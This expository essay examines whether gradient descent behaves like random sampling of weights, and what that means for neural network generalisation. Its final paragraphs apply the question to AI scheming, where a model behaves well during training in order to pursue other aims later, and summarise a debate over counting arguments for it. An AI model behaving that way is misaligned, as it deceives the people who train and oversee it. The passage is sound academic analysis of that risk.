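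SGD and random sampling had similar mean test errors, 1.88% and 1.61%. They had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random draws. For the most frequent functions, the two methods' probabilities were usually within a factor of ten of each other. Other networks and optimisers gave broadly similar results, and the agreement became closer as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

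This is the strongest evidence for the sampling premise, but the agreement across 913 functions is less remarkable than it may seem. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of each function is roughly a product of 100 factors, one for each image. Two methods that misclassify the same images at similar rates will therefore agree on the probabilities of hundreds of functions.

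The Gaussian process in this comparison also had to match target outputs of $-1$ and $+1$, a stricter condition than classifying the training images correctly. Guess-and-check accepts any network that classifies them all correctly, however close its outputs are to the decision boundary. This difference may be one reason Peleg and Hein found a larger advantage for SGD, though they also used far fewer training examples. Pakman and colleagues object that the close agreement depends on strong assumptions, such as infinite width, that do not directly apply to practical networks.

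The function-space approach makes progress on counting, which measurements of single basins leave unresolved. Of the $2^{100}$ possible sets of answers, more than half have between 47 and 53 errors, and only about $10^{-23}$% have three or fewer. Good functions can dominate only if their higher individual probability outweighs their rarity. Mingard and colleagues estimated that it does, using 20 randomly chosen functions for each number of errors. With probabilities this uneven, such a small sample may miss a few poor functions that have most of the probability at their error level.

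The sampling premise held much less well when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels. Mean test error was 13.4% with gradient training and 5.80% with random sampling. Functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3% of the random draws but only 24.3% of the training runs, so most runs ended at functions that random sampling did not produce. Mingard and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a weaker bias in the volumes, which lets other influences on training matter more.

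### When random networks are less biased towards simplicity

The scale of the starting weights can change how strongly random networks favour simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues used this to test the explanation in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023). Their networks had seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 units with tanh activations. They drew the starting weights from Gaussian distributions whose spread, $\sigma_w$, ranged from 1 to 8, and trained each network on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations until it fitted all 64.

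When the correct function was simple, networks that started with $\sigma_w=8$ did much worse on the other 64 inputs than those with $\sigma_w=1$. They also tended to learn functions more complicated than the correct one. When the correct function was very complicated, both did badly. An untrained network with $\sigma_w=8$ still strongly favoured simple functions, and the simplest was about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function.

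This was not enough because the number of functions grows roughly as $2^K$ with their complexity $K$. If each function has a probability proportional to $2^{-aK}$, the total probability at complexity $K$ is proportional to

$$2^K\times2^{-aK}=2^{(1-a)K}.$$

When $a=1$, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. When $a=0.8$, functions with complexity 120 are together about a million times as likely as those with complexity 20. Modestly weakening the bias can therefore shift almost all the volume to complicated functions.

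A large random start, such as one drawn with $\sigma_w=8$, is a typical draw from its own distribution, under which complicated functions have most of the volume. The argument therefore predicts poor generalisation, which Mingard, Rees and colleagues found. It makes no prediction about a random-label start, which is not a typical draw from any standard distribution.

The tanh experiment does not completely separate the effect of volume from the behaviour of gradient descent, since large starting weights can also prevent a network from learning useful features. Volume also cannot explain why the scale of the weights strongly affected SGD but hardly affected random sampling in Peleg and Hein's ReLU networks.

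### Whether volume explains generalisation

Pakman and colleagues accept that the volume hypothesis may describe networks correctly, but they do not consider it a basic explanation. They think good solutions have large volumes because of the bias towards simple functions. They call volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a foundation, because whether a solution generalises well depends on the new data as well as the training set.

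In the two-weight example, the solution $(1,1)$ is perfect if the true weights are $(1,1)$ but makes mistakes if they are $(2,0)$. The training example, the loss landscape and every volume in it are the same in both cases. Showing that good solutions fill most of the landscape therefore requires an assumption about what the correct function is like, as well as facts about the landscape.

The charge is weaker once one specifies how the new data arise. If training and test examples come from the same distribution, the volume of the good solutions is well defined, and Pakman and colleagues themselves estimate it with a test set. One can even bound the expected error from the training set alone. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a theorem about drawing random weights until they fit $m$ examples. If $P(S)$ is the probability that a single draw fits them and $\epsilon$ is the average error rate of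 the resulting solutions, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training set,

$$-\ln(1-\epsilon)\le\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)}+\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}.$$

Suppose there are two classes, $m=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$. If a random network fits the data with probability $10^{-500}$, the bound guarantees an average error of at most 11%. For random labels, $P(S)$ is typically about $2^{-10{,}000}$ or less, so the bound is at least 50%, no better than guessing. The volume of all the fitting weights alone can therefore indicate how well random fitting weights will predict. Applying the bound to SGD still requires the sampling premise.

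The charge of tautology applies to only part of the basin explanation. If solutions that generalise fill most of the volume of weight space that fits the training data, then weights sampled at random from that volume will, by definition, usually generalise. But the explanation also assumes that SGD behaves like random sampling, which experiments can show to be false.

A bias towards simple functions is not a complete explanation either, because it helps only if the correct function is also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that different measures of complexity were correlated but not identical, and left open which best captures the regularities of real data. Training also may not preserve a bias found in random networks.

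### Starting from a trained network

Fine-tuning starts from a network that has already learned something else, so the sampling premise no longer applies as stated. If training always starts from the same pretrained network, and that network does not already fit the new data, then $\mu_0(A)=0$ for every region $A$ of weights that fit the data. The probability that training ends in a given region therefore cannot be proportional to that region's volume under $\mu_0$. In McCoy and colleagues' BERT experiments, only the small final layer started from random weights.

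The premise partly holds again if we imagine drawing the starting weights from a Gaussian around the pretrained ones. In linear regression, gradient descent from these starting weights again gives the same distribution of solutions as random sampling. But the relevant volume is now that of solutions near the pretrained weights, and whether most of these are good depends on the earlier training.

Pretrained weights are as untypical of random initialisation as weights that have fitted random labels, and their influence can persist through later training in the same way. That influence is harmful after training on random labels, but useful when earlier training has left the weights at a good starting point, such as $(1,-1)$ in the two-weight example when the true weights are $(2,0)$. If the volume argument excludes untypical starts, Liu and colleagues' results don't count against it, but it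 also can't be used to predict anything about fine-tuning.

Pretraining starts from random weights, but large language models usually train on much of their pretraining text only once and do not fit all of it. A hypothesis about weights that fit every training example therefore does not strictly apply to them.

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue their developers' intended aims, have debated the same premise under the name of path dependence. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) call training highly path-dependent if small changes to the process can greatly change how the final model generalises. If path dependence is low, a general bias such as a preference for simple functions may be enough to predict the result. Ordinary image classifiers reach similar accuracy, which suggests low path dependence, but the BERT models performed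 very differently on sentences with swapped subjects and objects, which suggests high path dependence. Random-label starts are less direct evidence because they add a whole phase of training, which is not a small change.

The premise also matters in a dispute about scheming, in which a model behaves well during training to pursue other aims later. According to one counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer because many more possible goals lead to scheming than to sincere good behaviour. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, objected that similar reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks fail to generalise, since most functions that fit the training data do badly on new data. Hubinger replied that it is a mistake to count functions rather than the ways of implementing them, and that counting implementations favours simple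 functions.

Hubinger's reply resembles the function-space version of the volume premise. The reply can predict what training produces only if something like the sampling premise also holds, and the best evidence for that premise comes from small classifiers trained from random weights. Counting implementations across the whole of weight space cannot settle the question for either side when a model is fine-tuned from a pretrained one.
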